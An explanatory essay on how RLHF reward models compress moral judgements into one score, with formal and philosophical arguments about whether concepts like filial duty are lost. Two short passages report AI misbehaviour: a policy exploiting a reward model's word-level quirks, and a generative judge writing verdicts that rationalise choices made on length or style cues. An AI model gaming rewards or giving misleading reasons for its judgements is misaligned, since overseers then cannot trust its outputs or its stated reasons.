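# Reward Models as a Common Language for Values, and the Moral Concepts They May Erase

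## How a reward model turns moral judgements into one score

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an answer to a prompt a numerical score. Developers train it on judgements, made by people or other AI systems, about which of several answers is better. They then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), considerably influences how a chatbot talks about right and wrong. The people who make the judgements do not all share a moral vocabulary, the words and distinctions a community uses to describe and judge conduct. Much of the judging also happens in English or on text translated from English, so moral concepts with no ready translation may be lost.

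Suppose a user asks whether to leave a job abroad and go home to care for an ailing parent. One answer is based on filial duty (*xiào* in Mandarin). Another is based on personal autonomy, the idea that the user's life is their own to plan. A third takes no side and advises talking it over with a counsellor. All three are fluent and polite, and a reward model has to score them on a single scale.

### From three answers to a ranking

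Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI described what became the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, their paper on InstructGPT. They started from GPT-3, a model pretrained on broad internet text. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on these examples. The model then generated several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked the answers.

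Language first affects the score through the base model, because the ranking can only include answers that the model writes. If the model was trained on little Mandarin moral writing, or if it replies to a Mandarin question in English, the *xiào* answer may never appear among a handful of samples. InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

It enters again through the judges. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and over 96% of the data was in English. Contractors were generally told to skip items outside their expertise, though some used a translation service for simple instructions in languages they did not speak. Each ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so the three answers about the parent would give three pairs, and nine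 answers would give 36.

The reasons behind a ranking are lost at this point, before any score exists. If one contractor ranks the counsellor answer first because its tone is kind, and another does so because she finds duties to parents oppressive, they produce identical data. The InstructGPT contractors could also tick a box if an answer "expresses moral judgment", but this yes-or-no label was not used to fit the reward model. They would presumably have ticked it for both the answer based on *xiào* and the one based on autonomy.

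The instructions given to contractors also affect the score. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward epistemic humility, and suspect that this led them to favour answers that hedge and that the reward model then learned the same preference. Such an instruction gives the counsellor answer an advantage, regardless of anyone's views about parents.

Contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. To save money, the researchers had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so the data contain no record of disagreement about them. The researchers acknowledged that they had fitted the model to a particular group of people for a particular use, and thought it impossible to train one system that suits everyone's preferences at once.

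### Fitting the score

To get from rankings to numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians first used for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it in this form:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers, and the left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂. The function r gives each answer its score, exp is the exponential function, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same amount to every answer's score for a given prompt leaves it unchanged. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73%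 if y₁ scores one point higher than y₂, and to 88% if y₁ scores two points higher.

Fitting then means adjusting the reward model to make this loss as small as possible:

L = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

The symbol E stands for the average over all the comparisons in the data, y_w is the answer the judge preferred, and y_l is the one the judge rejected. The loss is large when the rejected answer scores higher. To build the reward model, developers typically copy the fine-tuned language model and replace its final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number, the scalar score.

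*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about people that is sufficient to derive this formula. It assumes that every answer to a given prompt has one fixed value, that each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias, and that the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution. On this reading, someone who lives by *xiào* and someone who puts autonomy first are measuring the same quantity with different errors. Sun and colleagues note that other derivations lead to the same formula, for instance by placing the randomness in the comparison itself, but those also give each answer a single score.

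Reward models also have very little data per answer. Sun and colleagues count more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models in the online arenas where people vote between chatbots, but in reward modelling an answer is typically compared with one other answer, once. The reward model therefore has to infer a score from an answer's resemblance to other answers. If the data contain few answers that reason from *xiào*, the score for such an answer will depend on which other answers the network treats as similar, which might be warm family advice and might equally be guilt-tripping.

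To test how well their scores carried over to new judges, Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, fitted reward models on four, and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the held-out group, against 72.4% for the groups used in fitting. The drop was small, but all the contractors were hired through the same process, so the result is little evidence of how well the scores would carry over to judges with a different moral vocabulary.

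### Training on the score

The model that developers now train to score well is called the policy. They reward it for high scores and penalise it for drifting away from where it started, by maximising

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy (the same model before this stage), and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the two have moved apart. The number β sets how much drift costs. The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form, which Rafailov and colleagues state as

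π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The probability of an answer after training is its probability before training, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score and divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it on their own. Real training only approximates this optimum, since nobody can sum over every possible answer.

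Both factors affect the *xiào* answer. The first is a multiplier, so if the reference policy almost never writes such an answer, the trained model will almost never write it either unless its score is enormous. The data contain no such answers, so there is no reason to expect a score that high. The second factor magnifies gaps between scores. With β at 0.5, a one-point gap multiplies the odds between two answers by about 7. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000, so a preference shared by 73% of judges can lead the model to write the preferred answer almost every time.

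Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. Rearranging the formula above gives the score as β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and the single score, which is now implicit in the policy.

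### Translated data, translated tests

Few languages have as much preference data as English, so researchers often translate English data. In *Language Chain in Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a GPT-5 model to translate 3,000 items from UltraFeedback, an English preference dataset, into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. Each item had a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, and the translated answers kept their original labels. They then trained the policy to rank the answers to each prompt in this order: preferred in the target language, preferred in English, rejected in the target language, rejected in English. This improved instruction-following, as they intended, in most of their comparisons. But the preferences in data built this way are still judgements of English answers. If none of those answers reasoned from *xiào*, none of the Chinese translations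 will either.

Tests of reward models also rely on translation. According to *CroCo* (2026), M-RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers after translation into 23 languages. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared a translated English knowledge test with tests written natively in five Nordic and Baltic languages, using 29 language models. The two kinds of test ranked the models very similarly on shared school and university material (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). For facts specific to Sweden, the correlation fell to 0.51, though the Swedish test was also the only one with open-ended questions, so its format may explain part of the fall. These results don't directly concern moral judgement, but they give some reason to doubt that a translated benchmark would reveal a reward model's mishandling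 of a locally important concept.

This system has a common language in two senses. The first is English, since most of the instructions, candidate answers and verdicts are in English or derive from it. The second is the score, which puts all the judgements in one unit. A one-point gap represents the same odds of preference whether the prompt is in Mandarin or English, and whether the answers differ over grammar or duty to parents. Training uses this unit to trade all these differences off against each other. Neither kind of common language requires the other, since a team could collect every judgement natively in forty languages and still fit one score, or keep several separate scores for judgements made entirely in English.

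### Four things that "erasure" can mean

People who say that training erases a moral concept may have quite different failures in mind, and these arise at different steps.

| Sense | Step in the pipeline | What happens to *xiào* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absence | Generating candidates | No answer using the concept ever reaches the people who judge. |
| Misranking | Comparing answers and fitting the reward model | People judge such answers, but the score places them wrongly for those who hold the concept. |
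| Disuse | Training the policy on the score | The model still knows the concept but stops using it unless asked. |
| Forgetting | Training the policy, where updates damage earlier knowledge | The model can no longer use the concept correctly even when asked. |

A low score for the *xiào* answer is not necessarily a misranking, because someone who takes filial duty seriously might still think the answer lectures the user and deserves third place. Disuse can happen without any misranking. If most judges, including those who hold *xiào*, mildly prefer the counsellor answer, the exponential factor can almost entirely remove the other two from what the model writes, even though every score is right.

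Forgetting is the most drastic of the four, and something similar has happened before. After reinforcement learning, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the damage by mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the updates, but translation still lagged behind GPT-3. This kind of training can therefore weaken a language skill that nobody meant to change. To find out whether it does the same to a moral concept, researchers would have to ask the model about the concept directly.

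### Reward models in 2026

Human feedback is now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes it alongside verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a mathematics or coding problem, and rubric rewards, where a language model scores an answer against written criteria and the scores are combined into one number. Nobody can check whether an answer about the ailing parent is right, so questions like it rely on human feedback and rubrics.

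The reward models themselves come in two main kinds. A scalar reward model, like the one described so far, outputs its number without explanation. A generative reward model, or generative judge, writes text first. A prompt template in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) shows the usual order of work: define the criteria, evaluate each answer against them, then assign a score from 0 to 10. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) the last step is plain arithmetic:

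s(x, y) = Σ w_k a_k / Σ w_k

Here a_k is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if it does not, w_k is a weight fixed in advance, and the sums run over all the criteria. An answer gets credit for showing an understanding of *xiào* only if the rubric includes a criterion such as "takes the duty to the parent seriously", and someone still has to decide how much weight to give that criterion relative to the others.

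The written reasons are also less informative than they look. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a generative judge by rewarding it mainly for picking the right winner. Its accuracy on winners rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the accuracy of its verdicts on individual criteria, measured against evaluations derived from human feedback, fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. They interpret this as after-the-fact rationalisation, in which the judge picks a winner from cues such as length or style and then writes verdicts to match. When they also trained the judge on its criteria and verdicts, the accuracy of those verdicts rose to 65.8%, though the output that counts is still a single preference.

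Generative judges have not replaced scalar models. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a comparison on long answers, scalar models mostly did better overall, while generative judges did better on mathematical reasoning. English can also influence generative judges. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) built a generative judge for 72 languages. Where their source data lacked rubrics, they had GPT-4.1 write them in English and, for some versions of the training data, then translate them. The judge also performed best when its instructions and reasoning were in English.

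Developers only partly document their production systems. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for four large Chinese models, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. For GLM-5's chat data, it lists instruction following, expressiveness, creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues. DeepSeek-V4's training uses a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. The process is also more complex than training one model on one score. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its developers first train more than ten specialist models, partly by reinforcement learning, and then train a single final model to imitate them all.

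### Three views of the loss

On the erasure view, a single common score inevitably loses part of what some moral concepts mean, because they have no faithful counterpart in other languages and the score cannot represent what sets them apart. Hsieh and Lian (2026) argue similarly in *Language Unalignability* that multilingual benchmarks with a single scalar measure of cultural competence encourage models to flatten such differences.

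On the common-score view, one reward model can rank answers well in many languages because the multilingual language model it is built on already represents much of their meaning in a form shared across languages. What the reward model learns from English comparisons would then largely carry over to other languages, and it could fairly score answers that use concepts with no English name.

On the data view, reward models do lose moral concepts, but the loss comes from who judges, in which language, and which candidate answers they are given. With different judges, languages and candidate answers, a single score of the same form would keep concepts that current reward models lose.

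## The view that a common score erases moral concepts

Two arguments support the erasure view, one about translation and one about comparison. They are easy to confuse because philosophers use the word "incommensurable" in both. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls the word's uses a jumble of loosely related ideas. When the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend call two theories incommensurable, they mean roughly that nobody can translate one into the terms of the other. Many moral philosophers call two goods incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good.

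### Concepts as clouds of uses

Hsieh and Lian attack what they call the translation-isomorphism assumption, which holds that, idioms aside, every concept in one language has an equivalent in any other, so a translator could carry a meaning across and back without loss. Benchmark designers rely on this assumption whenever they mark a translation against a single reference answer.

In place of the dictionary entry, Hsieh and Lian put a cloud. Collect the recorded sentences that contain an expression, and run each one through a multilingual encoder, a network that turns a word in its context into a long list of numbers. Each use becomes a point in space, and similar uses land close together. To translate the expression is then to send each point in the source cloud to a point in the target cloud. They set two conditions on this mapping, τ:

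- **Matching centres.** ‖τ(μ_A) − μ_B‖ < ε, where μ_A and μ_B are the average positions of the two clouds. The centre of the first must land within a small distance ε of the centre of the second.
- **Matching internal structure.** Points that were close neighbours before the mapping must still be close neighbours after it, in roughly the same order. The average change in rank must stay below a second tolerance, δ.

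A pair of expressions is unalignable if no mapping meets both conditions.

Their running example is the Mandarin *xīnkǔ le*, a phrase that acknowledges someone's effort. A boss can say it to a subordinate, a colleague to another colleague, or a customer to someone providing a service, and anyone can say it ironically. Hsieh and Lian hold that these four uses occupy distinguishable regions of the cloud, because the phrase carries information about rank and about who owes whom. They think English "worked hard" has a much flatter cloud. A mapping can therefore align the centres of the two clouds while making the four uses overlap.

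A benchmark with one reference translation cannot detect this. If the reference is "good job" in all four contexts, a system that writes "good job" every time gets full marks. Hsieh and Lian seem to mean this when they charge that a single metric encourages "probabilistic flattening". A system can score well by giving the most likely translation everywhere, and distinguishing the four uses does not raise its score.

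The definition requires each Mandarin use to map to an actual use of one particular English expression. Without this restriction, both conditions would be trivial to meet, since sliding the whole Mandarin cloud across until the centres coincide leaves every neighbour in place. Human translators aren't restricted in this way. They can write "good job" to the subordinate and "thanks for your trouble" to the courier, and explain the irony in a clause. Unalignability is therefore a precise version of a lexical gap, and it doesn't imply that an English reader could never learn what *xīnkǔ le* means.

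A word's meaning can also change within one language. *Qíng* now means feeling or affection, but in classical Chinese it centred on the facts of a situation. No single English word covers both meanings. Hsieh and Lian point out that models learn mostly from web text written after 2000. A model could therefore handle the modern sense of an old moral word well and still misread the tradition behind it.

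### What the data support

The clouds for *xīnkǔ le* are illustrations, and one figure uses synthetic points. The paper's measurements concern other things. In a preliminary test, Gemini 2.5 Flash translated ten sentences per language between English and 204 languages. Language family and the amount of available text each predicted the quality of translations out of English equally well, while script was not a significant predictor. Hsieh and Lian take this as a sign that structure matters more than unfamiliar spelling. But they tested each factor separately, so the result can't show whether family still matters once the amount of text is held fixed. The same doubt applies to their second result, that Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on linguistics-olympiad puzzles ranged from 0.70 for language isolates to 0.25 for South American languages.

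Their third piece of evidence is a case study of Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan, in nine models. Inside the models, Yami grouped with related languages and with others that have little text online. Hsieh and Lian then restricted part of the fine-tuning to neurons that a standard method identifies as specific to Yami. This improved translation by only 0.29 points more than using the same number of random neurons, as measured by BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation out of 100. The interval ran from −0.82 to 1.24, so there may be no difference. They interpret this as a gap between what a model encodes and what an intervention can use. The grouping closely followed how much text each language has (a correlation of 0.88), and they concede that their evidence does not settle whether more data would fix the behavioural failures.

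They also propose replacing the single metric with a profile of four measures. One of these, pragmatic-load disagreement, compares the continuation a model picks with the one most native speakers pick, and allows for disagreement among the speakers. It would be a good test for a reward model, but so far it is only a proposal. The paper is about evaluation, and the single score it criticises is a benchmark score. Its main examples are politeness formulas, honorifics and words whose sense has shifted. The debt implied in *xīnkǔ le* is about as close as it comes to a moral concept. Studies of moral words are more directly relevant to the erasure view.

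### Whole traditions

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made a bolder claim in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral relativism*, he held that moral traditions have incommensurable standards of justification as well as incommensurable values, but that people can still compare traditions by how well each resolves its own problems. If he is right, an annotator who marks down the *xiào* answer as badly argued may be applying a standard that the answer's tradition does not share.

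The best-known objection, from Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), predates the book. Davidson asked how anyone could discover that another people's concepts were radically different from their own. Suppose two friends watch a ketch sail past and one admires the "handsome yawl". He has either misidentified the boat or uses the word differently, and the other can tell which only by assuming that he is right about most other things. Interpreting a foreign language takes the same assumption on a larger scale, so an interpreter who finds a difference will also find a great deal of agreement. Davidson also noted that the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who thought Hopi and English could not be "calibrated", used English to convey what his Hopi sentences meant.

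This is a good objection to the idea of a moral world that outsiders cannot understand, but it does not rule out smaller failures of translation. Davidson granted that one language may have simple predicates with no match in another. Hsieh and Lian deny that translation is indeterminate in every case. Someone who complains that English has lost *xiào* can usually explain what is missing, in English, in a page or two, but a one-word gloss omits most of that explanation.

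Cooper (2015), in *MacIntyre's Theory of Translation and Enquiry*, argues that MacIntyre is much closer to Davidson than he looks. For MacIntyre, untranslatability lasts only until someone fluent in both traditions invents ways of saying in one what people could previously say only in the other, as he thought Aquinas did for Aristotle and Augustine. Such a person has what MacIntyre calls a second first language, learned from the inside as a child learns, rather than from a phrasebook as a tourist does. On Cooper's reading, the test of this fluency is whether the person can put a word to a new kind of use and have it make sense. Lee and colleagues translated English preference data and kept the original labels, which looks like working from a phrasebook. A base model trained on a lot of Mandarin moral argument might do better, and nothing in MacIntyre or Davidson rules that out.

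### The small-improvement argument

The second argument would apply even if everyone spoke one language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* introduces it with Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, but to many people it doesn't seem to be. Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument.

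It carries over to the user with an ailing parent. Let A be the answer based on *xiào* and B the one based on autonomy, and let A⁺ be A with a useful paragraph on care leave added. A judge might hold that:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A⁺ is better than A.
3. A⁺ is not better than B.

Suppose a score r is higher for one answer than for another exactly when the first is better. By (1), neither r(A) nor r(B) is higher, so r(A) = r(B), since two real numbers are equal if neither is higher. By (2), r(A⁺) > r(A), so r(A⁺) > r(B). A⁺ would then be better than B, which contradicts (3). Changing the units or retraining the network won't help, because the scores would still be real numbers.

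A developer could instead require only that better answers get higher scores. Scores of 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for A⁺ meet that requirement. They preserve the one comparison the judge accepts, A⁺ over A, but add two that the judge rejects, B over A and A⁺ over B. So the immediate fault of a scalar score is that it adds rankings, which the word "erasure" doesn't describe well.

Suppose judges prefer A⁺ to A 88% of the time and split evenly when comparing B with either one, and the data contain equal numbers of all three comparisons. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B about 0.54 above A, and A⁺ about 0.54 above B. The fitted model then predicts 75% instead of 88% for A⁺ over A, and 63% instead of 50% for both B over A and A⁺ over B. If β is 0.1, training on these scores multiplies the odds of A⁺ over B by about 230, although the judges had no preference between them.

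Some philosophers reject the argument because they think the careers are comparable and we don't know enough to compare them. John Broome and others attribute the difficulty to vagueness. On their view, "better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and one of the ordinary relations holds, but it is indeterminate which. Chang thinks the options can be "on a par", a fourth relation in which they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. The argument also assumes that whatever beats one of two equals beats the other, and a determined defender of complete rankings could reject that assumption.

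These replies have different consequences for a reward model. If the problem is ignorance, a correct score exists and better-informed judges would get closer to it. If it is vagueness, many scores are equally acceptable, and choosing one of them is false precision. If Chang is right, no score is correct. Yet the judges might make the same choices in all three cases, so we can't tell from preference data alone which philosopher is right.

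Another, more practical limit is that people usually compare things in a particular respect. Two careers that nobody can rank overall may be easy to rank by pay. Similarly, annotators can find one answer more useful than another without deciding between filial duty and autonomy. An annotator who is torn between A and B might rank the counsellor answer above both without hesitation. Incommensurable values therefore make answers unrankable only some of the time, and how often depends on what the instructions ask annotators to compare.

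### Three ways to get an even split

Suppose the judges split 50–50 between A and B, so Bradley–Terry gives both the same score. At least three different states of opinion produce this split, and we can tell them apart by showing the judges A⁺ or asking them about the same pair again.

| State of opinion | A against B | A⁺ against B | Same judge, asked again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifference: every judge finds A and B equally good | 50–50 | Most choose A⁺ | Choice varies |
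| Incomparability: no judge can rank them, so each picks arbitrarily | 50–50 | Still about 50–50 | Choice varies |
| Division: half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B | 50–50 | Still about 50–50 | Choice stays the same |

Inattention is a fourth possibility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual choice model in machine learning, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β · expected utility). This β measures how reliably a person picks the better option and is unrelated to the drift penalty in training. As β approaches zero, the choice between any two options approaches 50–50, even for A⁺ against A.

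A model should treat these cases differently. If judges are indifferent, either answer will do. If they cannot rank the two, it may be more useful to tell the user that the choice is hard and why. If they are divided, always giving one answer fails half of the people. But an ordinary preference dataset records only the first comparison in the table. Most InstructGPT comparisons had a single judge, so we can't even tell from those data whether a population is divided or undecided. A "tie" button would help identify division, but indifferent and torn judges would both press it. Asking judges the same question again is also an imperfect test, because those who chose arbitrarily may remember their choice and repeat it.

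### Thick concepts and thin preferences

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "thick concept" in 1985. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* lists treachery, brutality and courage among his examples. Calling an act brutal both describes and condemns it. "Bad" is thin by comparison, since it condemns without describing much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* adds that thick concepts often belong to a particular way of life. For example, "chaste" has a role in one kind of sexual morality, and a society with a different one may lack the concept.

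*Xiào* is thick in this sense, and philosophers disagree about whether an outsider could separate its description from its evaluation. John McDowell argued that someone who could not even imagine holding a community's values would be unable to predict how its members apply their moral words to new cases, because the cases have nothing in common except from the perspective of those values. If he is right, anyone who applies *xiào* by the definition "dutiful care for parents, plus approval" will get some cases wrong. Others think the two parts can be separated. Stephan Burton, for instance, analysed thick terms as meaning roughly "good (or bad) in virtue of some particular instance of" a description, and left context to determine the instance.

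McDowell's argument is less damaging to reward models than it first appears, because his outsider has only neutral descriptions to go on, whereas a language model is trained on millions of sentences in which insiders praise and blame each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts. They object to the next step, fitting a utility function to preferences. A preference only orders two options, so it is about as thin as an evaluative concept can be, and the fitted function is just as thin. Without the reasons behind a preference, they argue, a model is unlikely to predict the person's view of a new case.

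Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people can't always rank their options. Someone choosing between a democracy where they risk poverty and a secure country without political freedom may have no preference either way, without finding the two equal. They call this a preferential gap and cite experiments in which people's preferences are incomplete. Scalar rewards can't represent such gaps, so they suggest alternatives such as a vector of several scores. They also grant that utility functions are useful because they are compact, and describe their own arguments as relatively brief. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) extends the programme to institutions under the name "thick models of value".

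Another of Williams's worries fits RLHF surprisingly well. He thought that when people step back from their traditional concepts and ask in thin terms whether this is the right way to go on, they tend to lose those concepts. Annotators who choose the "better" answer thousands of times are applying a thin concept to thick material. The usual objection to Williams is that people may keep a concept but stop using it. Similarly, a language model could forget a concept or retain it without using it.

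### From two arguments to one claim

Neither argument establishes the erasure view by itself. The translation argument does not depend on scalars, because a team that scored answers on twelve separate scales would also lose the distinctions in *xīnkǔ le* if its data were translated from English. A scalar reward model also does not have to preserve the cloud. It scores an answer to a particular prompt, so with enough judgements from Mandarin speakers, it could use a single number per answer to score the phrase high where it suits the relationship and low where it does not. Taken alone, the translation argument therefore supports the data view more than the erasure view.

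The comparison argument applies even within a single language. Raz's lawyer and clarinettist both speak English, and a score that ranked their careers would still be wrong. The argument also gives no reason to expect one answer to lose more often than another. When judges can't rank two answers, a scalar model may score either one higher, so an arbitrary score would displace the autonomy answer as readily as the *xiào* answer. Erasure requires a further reason why the concept without an English name would lose repeatedly.

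A concept can be tied to one culture without being hard to reduce to "better", and vice versa, although many thick concepts are both and so seem to link the two properties. *Xīnkǔ le* is hard to translate but poses no dilemma, while English speakers can find courage and prudence impossible to rank even though both words translate reasonably well.

A more promising argument starts from how the score is fitted. When judges don't settle which answer is better, something else has to determine which scores higher, such as the wording of the instructions, a majority among the annotators, or a resemblance to answers they have already praised. If most of the instructions and praised answers are in English, and most of the annotators are English speakers, these tie-breakers will usually favour concepts that English speakers recognise. Training then turns a small, unjustified difference in score into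 a habit. The need for a tie-breaker follows from using a scalar score at all, but the tilt towards English depends on who supplies the data, which a developer could change without giving up the single score.

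## The view that one score can serve many languages

The common-score view combines a mathematical claim with an empirical one. The mathematical claim is that a single number per answer can record any consistent ranking of answers, whatever moral concepts the ranking depends on. The empirical claim is that a reward model trained on comparisons in one language, usually English, also ranks answers sensibly in others. Someone can accept the mathematical claim and still doubt that English comparisons are a good guide to ranking answers in Mandarin.

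### Numbers that reproduce a ranking

The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* give the basic result. Take a finite or countable set of options, and let x ≽ y mean that someone finds x at least as good as y. Then a function U that gives each option a real number, such that

x ≽ y if and only if U(x) ≥ U(y),

exists exactly when the relation ≽ is complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two options, x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both). Transitive means that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

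For a finite set, we can prove this by counting. Let U(x) be the number of options that x is at least as good as, including x itself. If a judge ranks the *xiào* answer first, the counsellor answer second and the autonomy answer third, the answers score 3, 2 and 1. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so its count can't be lower. If y is strictly better than x, the count for y includes everything in the count for x and also y itself, so it is higher. Completeness guarantees that one of these two cases holds. Counting fails for an infinite list, but we can assign numbers to the options one at a time, because there is always another number between any two. This method covers a chatbot's answers, which are countable because they are finite strings from a fixed vocabulary.

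The theorem applies whatever the reasons for ranking one answer above another. It even covers a judge who refuses to trade duty to parents against anything else. Suppose this judge grades answers in whole numbers, from 0 to 5 for duty and from 0 to 9 for all other merits combined. The score 10 × duty + merits then always puts duty first and uses the other merits only to break ties. An MIT OpenCourseWare exercise is to show that a ranking of this kind has no numerical representation, but that is true only when the options vary continuously. So a common scale does not by itself require trading duty to parents against other merits.

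The score is also only the last step of a long computation. The network first turns the prompt and the answer into a long list of features, and its final layer takes a weighted sum of them. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) writes the score in its theoretical analysis as φ·ψ(x, y), where ψ(x, y) is the list of features for prompt x and answer y, and φ is the weights. Two answers can have equal scores and very different features. Some combination of features could track whether an answer takes filial duty seriously, and could raise the score when the parent is ailing and lower it when the parent is violent. An examiner who gives an essay 72 has likewise used many considerations that the mark doesn't show.

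The score also doesn't have to convey the concept to the policy, because the policy writes the answers itself. If answers about *xiào* score higher, the policy will write more of them.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, a property they call order consistency. They prove that a model that closely matches the annotators' choices will, with high probability, also match the order of the true scores. This is enough for a developer who generates several answers and keeps the best one. But reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which the theorem doesn't cover and the fitting procedure determines. Scores of 1, 2 and 30 give the same order as 1, 2 and 3, but with the drift penalty β at 1, ideal training multiplies the odds of the top answer over the second by about 1.4 trillion on the first set and by 2.7 on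 the second.

### What the theorem assumes

Completeness is the most doubtful assumption, and the small-improvement argument is a direct objection to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that people often manage without it. Someone choosing among five objects who already prefers one of them doesn't need to rank the other four. A developer who only wants the best answer may not need completeness either, unless the two answers nobody can rank against each other are both at the top.

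A scalar score can also represent some gaps in a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a scheme in which a difference in score counts as a preference only if it exceeds a threshold, δ. The scheme suits differences too small to notice, such as one more grain of sugar in a cup of coffee. It also fits the judge who could not rank the filial answer A against the autonomy answer B, and still could not after a useful paragraph turned A into A⁺. Suppose δ is 1 and the scores are 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 1.2 for A⁺. Then A⁺ is preferred to A, but neither is ranked against B, which matches the judge's three verdicts.

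A threshold only works for small improvements. Suppose adding another paragraph to A⁺ produces A⁺⁺, which the judge prefers to A⁺ but still can't rank against B. A⁺⁺ must then score more than 2 points above A, so B can't be within 1 point of both A and A⁺⁺, as the threshold requires. Giving each answer a range would solve the problem, but a range takes two numbers instead of one score. Standard training also has no threshold and acts on every gap, however small.

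Preferences can fail to be transitive too. An annotator might prefer answer A to B because it is warmer, B to C because it is more accurate, and C to A because it is more respectful towards the parent. No score can reproduce such a cycle. Many economists regard cycles as irrational, so they would probably consider this an advantage of the score.

The theorem also assumes a single ranking. It doesn't provide a way to combine the rankings of people who disagree, and it doesn't guarantee that a network will find the right numbers from mostly English comparisons. Whether networks find those numbers well enough to be useful is an experimental question.

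### Reusing a reward model in another language

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) ran the main early test in *Reuse Your Rewards*. They trained a reward model on human judgements in one language, used it to improve a policy in another, and compared the result with the original policy. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

The researchers used human ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and ranked dialogue replies in English, Spanish and Russian. They improved the summarisers both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. For dialogue they used best-of-n, because reinforcement learning didn't work on that dataset. Two large language models judged the results, and for some language pairs, native or advanced speakers also compared 100 or 250 outputs per pair.

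Reward models trained in another language generally improved the policy, and for some language pairs human judges preferred the improved policy more than 70% of the time. Wu and colleagues also tried translating the preference data and training a reward model in the target language. Across the 30 pairs of different languages in the summarisation task, reusing the original reward model did slightly better, with an average win rate of 58.8% against 57.5%.

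A reward model trained in another language sometimes produced a better policy than one trained in the policy's own language. Wu and colleagues suspect that a reward model picks up quirks of its own language, such as a tendency to score certain words highly, which a policy writing in that language can exploit. A policy writing in another language rarely produces those words. There is some evidence for this, since word counts alone explained slightly more of the variance in a reward model's scores when it scored text in its own language (65%, against 63% for other languages). If this explanation is right, a common score has an advantage over a local one, though the difference is small.

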